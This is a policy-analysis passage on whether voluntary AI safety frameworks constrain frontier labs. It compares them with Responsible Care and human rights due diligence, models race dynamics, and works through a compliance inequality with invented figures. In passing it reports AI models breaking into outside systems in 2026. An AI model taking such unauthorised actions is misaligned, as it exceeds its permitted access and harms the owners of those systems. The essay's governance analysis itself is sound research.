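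AI safety failures are also harder for outsiders to see. An engineer can photograph a cracked column in a Dhaka factory, but a failed safety test exists only in a company's own records. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how the laboratories define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results, without having to justify their decisions to any outside forum. The American government's scheme for vetting models before release will not help the public much, because it is voluntary and, as Forlini (2026) reported in August, the White House has no plans to publish the criteria.

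*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while they are in use, and rates self-regulation the weakest. Three of the technical checks it considers cannot work under self-regulation, because they need a trusted third party to certify the results. The rating depends partly on how the study defines self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent auditors. Self-regulation does best on monitoring a model's written reasoning, which a developer can do without an outside certifier.

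The White House accord of September 2026 would bring in outside auditors, but it sets out no consequences for a company that fails an audit. President Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Responsible Care added auditors but no penalties, and its members' emissions did not change in response.

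### What the older schemes did not face

Delay hurts an AI company more than it hurt a chemical firm, because the AI company may lose the lead for good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three companies, each choosing how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A company that gets ahead is more likely to win the market, but speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Each company therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it creates.

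Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe for a company to accept it. If the chance starts at 75%, a racing company accepts the delay only if the chance falls to about 72.8%, while three companies under a common rule would accept it for a fall to 74.94%. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, it achieves 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, because its rivals slow down only a little. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold and that the White House accord, which does not cover speed, will not slow the race.

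These numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than measure it. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research and then chose the strength of the competition to match, so competition was bound to look important. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing company demands a safety gain about seven times as large as the common rule requires, instead of 33 times.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives voluntary restraint a better chance. In its model of two firms, safety research advances at a steady rate, and evenly matched firms both pause as long as their AI systems are not too far ahead of it. Beyond that point they race. When the danger is moderate, each firm pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. A public framework could then matter a great deal, because firms could use it to judge what to expect of each other.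 The model also implies that a pledge comes too late once capabilities are far ahead of safety research.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines punishment when developers can promise each other to work safely. If one breaks the promise, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish it. A developer that punishes a rival also slows itself down, which is a disadvantage in a race, but an institution doesn't have this problem. Neither can punish a developer that refuses to make the promise.

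*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides limited experimental evidence that falling behind leads competitors to develop AI less safely. The race was short and artificial, and the pattern came from exploratory analysis, not a prediction made in advance. If it holds for companies, the leaders' frameworks are a poor guide to how the rest of the industry will behave, and the companies just behind them deserve closer attention.

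The potential harm from AI is also different. Accidents may have fallen under Responsible Care because an explosion destroys the company's own plant. An AI catastrophe would hurt the developer too, but the damage could exceed anything it could pay, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives as one reason not to rely on self-regulation. Companies also learn slowly from rare harms, because a careless company will usually get away with it. The break-ins of 2026 are an exception, since they were frequent and small enough to learn from, and OpenAI changed its practice after them.

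Employees hardly appear in the records of the older schemes. AI researchers are scarce, well informed and able to leave for a rival, and some at OpenAI signed this summer's petition to slow AI development. One of them, Leo Gao, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But so far their leverage looks limited, and they can probably do more to expose broken promises than to prevent them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Thomas takes the resignations of safety researchers as a sign that competition is winning.

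AI companies are asking for regulation, whereas the chemical industry wrote Responsible Care to repair its reputation, not to invite a law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote, called self-regulation a first step that was unlikely to be enough. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Still, critics of Europe's due diligence laws warned that companies may support a law in order to weaken it. One test is whether a company's proposal would require anything the company does not already do. OpenAI, for example, presents the commitments that developers have already adopted as building blocks for its federal framework.

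### A two-month delay

Under the compliance inequality (c < p × s), a company keeps a promise when the cost of keeping it is less than the expected loss from breaking it. Suppose a company's framework requires it to hold back a new model for two months because the model has failed a safety test. Outsiders would see a release but not the failed test, so p is the chance that they learn about the test.

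In an invented example, the delay postpones $300 million of profit and sends customers worth $500 million to a rival, so the cost of the delay, c, is $800 million. If outsiders find out, the company loses $1.5 billion through cancelled contracts, departing staff and nervous investors.

| Invented figures, in $ million | c | p | s | p × s | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside assessors | 800 | 0.3 | 1,500 | 450 | Releases the model |
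| Assessors who can publish what they find | 800 | 0.6 | 1,500 | 900 | Waits |
| No assessors, but a $900 million fine | 800 | 0.3 | 2,400 | 720 | Releases the model |
| Assessors and the fine | 800 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 1,440 | Waits |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change any of these results. The assessors would, but only if they can publish their findings. Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal models, so p may stay close to 0.3 for those models.

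The company also has a selfish reason to wait. If the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost the company $50 billion by half a percentage point, it is worth $250 million to the company. That reduces c to $550 million, which is still more than $450 million. If the same disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion, the delay is worth $5 billion to them, but the company does not count that benefit.

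If every company has to wait, customers have nowhere else to go, so the delay costs each company only the $300 million. That gives even a company that would break its own promise a good reason to ask for a common rule. But once its rivals are waiting, a company that releases early keeps its $300 million and can take customers from all of them, so the temptation is as large as before. A common rule makes companies more willing to sign up, but it needs inspectors and penalties to make them comply, as much as a single company's promise does.

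### What each view expects

On the norms view, today's frameworks are an early stage, and practice will catch up with them. Courts may help, since a judge deciding whether a developer was negligent could look at what the industry says a careful developer does. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's pause in September 2026, which went beyond what its framework clearly required. But the human rights record is discouraging, because the gap between companies' policies and their practices had not narrowed a decade after the UN endorsed its principles.

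The cover view predicts that companies will continue to loosen promises as they come close to having to keep them, and will cite the accord when anyone proposes a law. Anthropic's revision a week before it switched on its stronger safeguards fits this prediction. So does the reaction of David Sacks, a White House adviser, to the accord. Basu reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". But a company using its framework purely as cover would probably not have shelved a finished model, as OpenAI did.

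On the club view, companies that give assessors real access and face a serious loss if caught breaking their commitments will change their practice, and the others will mostly write documents. This prediction fits the older schemes best. It also implies that the accord's audits will achieve little unless someone, perhaps an insurer, a large customer or a regulator, acts on the findings.

### Forecasts that could fail

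| Forecast, to the end of 2028 | Finding it rests on | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight of the ten most capable developers publish a full framework | All 20 drug companies in the Index now have an access strategy | Three or more of the ten have none |
| Companies keep promises to publish more often than promises to hold back a model | Human rights terms are in far more supplier contracts than fair buying practices are | They keep promises to hold back at least as often |
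| Rankings change disclosure before they change testing or security | Drug companies' access plans spread much faster than lower prices did | Assessors find better testing or security at ranked companies before disclosure scores rise |
| Safeguards improve more on released models than on internal ones | Practice changed most where outsiders could check conditions and someone acted on the result | Safeguards on internal models improve at least as much |
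| No company holds back a finished model for two months while a close rival releases one, unless a law or a recent incident forces it | Gan's model, and the pledges to pause that companies weakened in 2025 and 2026 | One company does so |
| Any federal law mostly copies steps already in the frameworks | The French, German and EU laws took their steps from the UN Guiding Principles | Its main duties appear in no company's framework |

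The forecast about publishing frameworks is the most likely to come true and the least informative, because European and American laws now require frameworks from many developers. Chinese companies are the most likely exceptions. If the forecast comes true, proponents of all three views can cite it as support.

The 2023 White House commitments give early support to the forecast about promises that are easy to keep. Wang and colleagues found evidence that at least 14 of the 16 signatories worked with industry peers or standards bodies, which takes little effort and may bring some influence. They found evidence that only five reported their safety evaluations. Reporting is much less of a burden than holding back a model, so this drop suggests that few companies would keep a promise to delay a release. That is hard to check because situations that require a delay are rare. A fair comparison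 might need ten or more cases in which a model failed a test that should have stopped its release, and outsiders would have to know about all of them.

OpenAI has already nearly refuted the forecast about delay by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which set it back about a month. But it made that decision during a run of security incidents and under heavy public pressure. A similar decision in a year without either would be much stronger evidence that a framework can restrain a company on its own.

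Comparing a company's released models with its internal ones is the best test of the club view, because both have the same staff, framework and public reputation behind them, but outsiders can see more of the released models. The comparison is imperfect because released models also have millions of users, who give the company other reasons to add safeguards. California's law also covers the risks of internal use, which should narrow the difference between the two groups if the state enforces it. The test would require the assessors to publish at least a summary score for each group, and OpenAI would have to agree to that.

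Whoever runs these tests will need to copy every framework on a fixed date and judge the companies against that copy. Otherwise a company could avoid breaking a promise by deleting it first. Some deletions are sensible, so the testers should count a deleted promise as broken unless the company replaced it with something at least as strict. They should also define "as strict" before they know which companies the definition will hurt.
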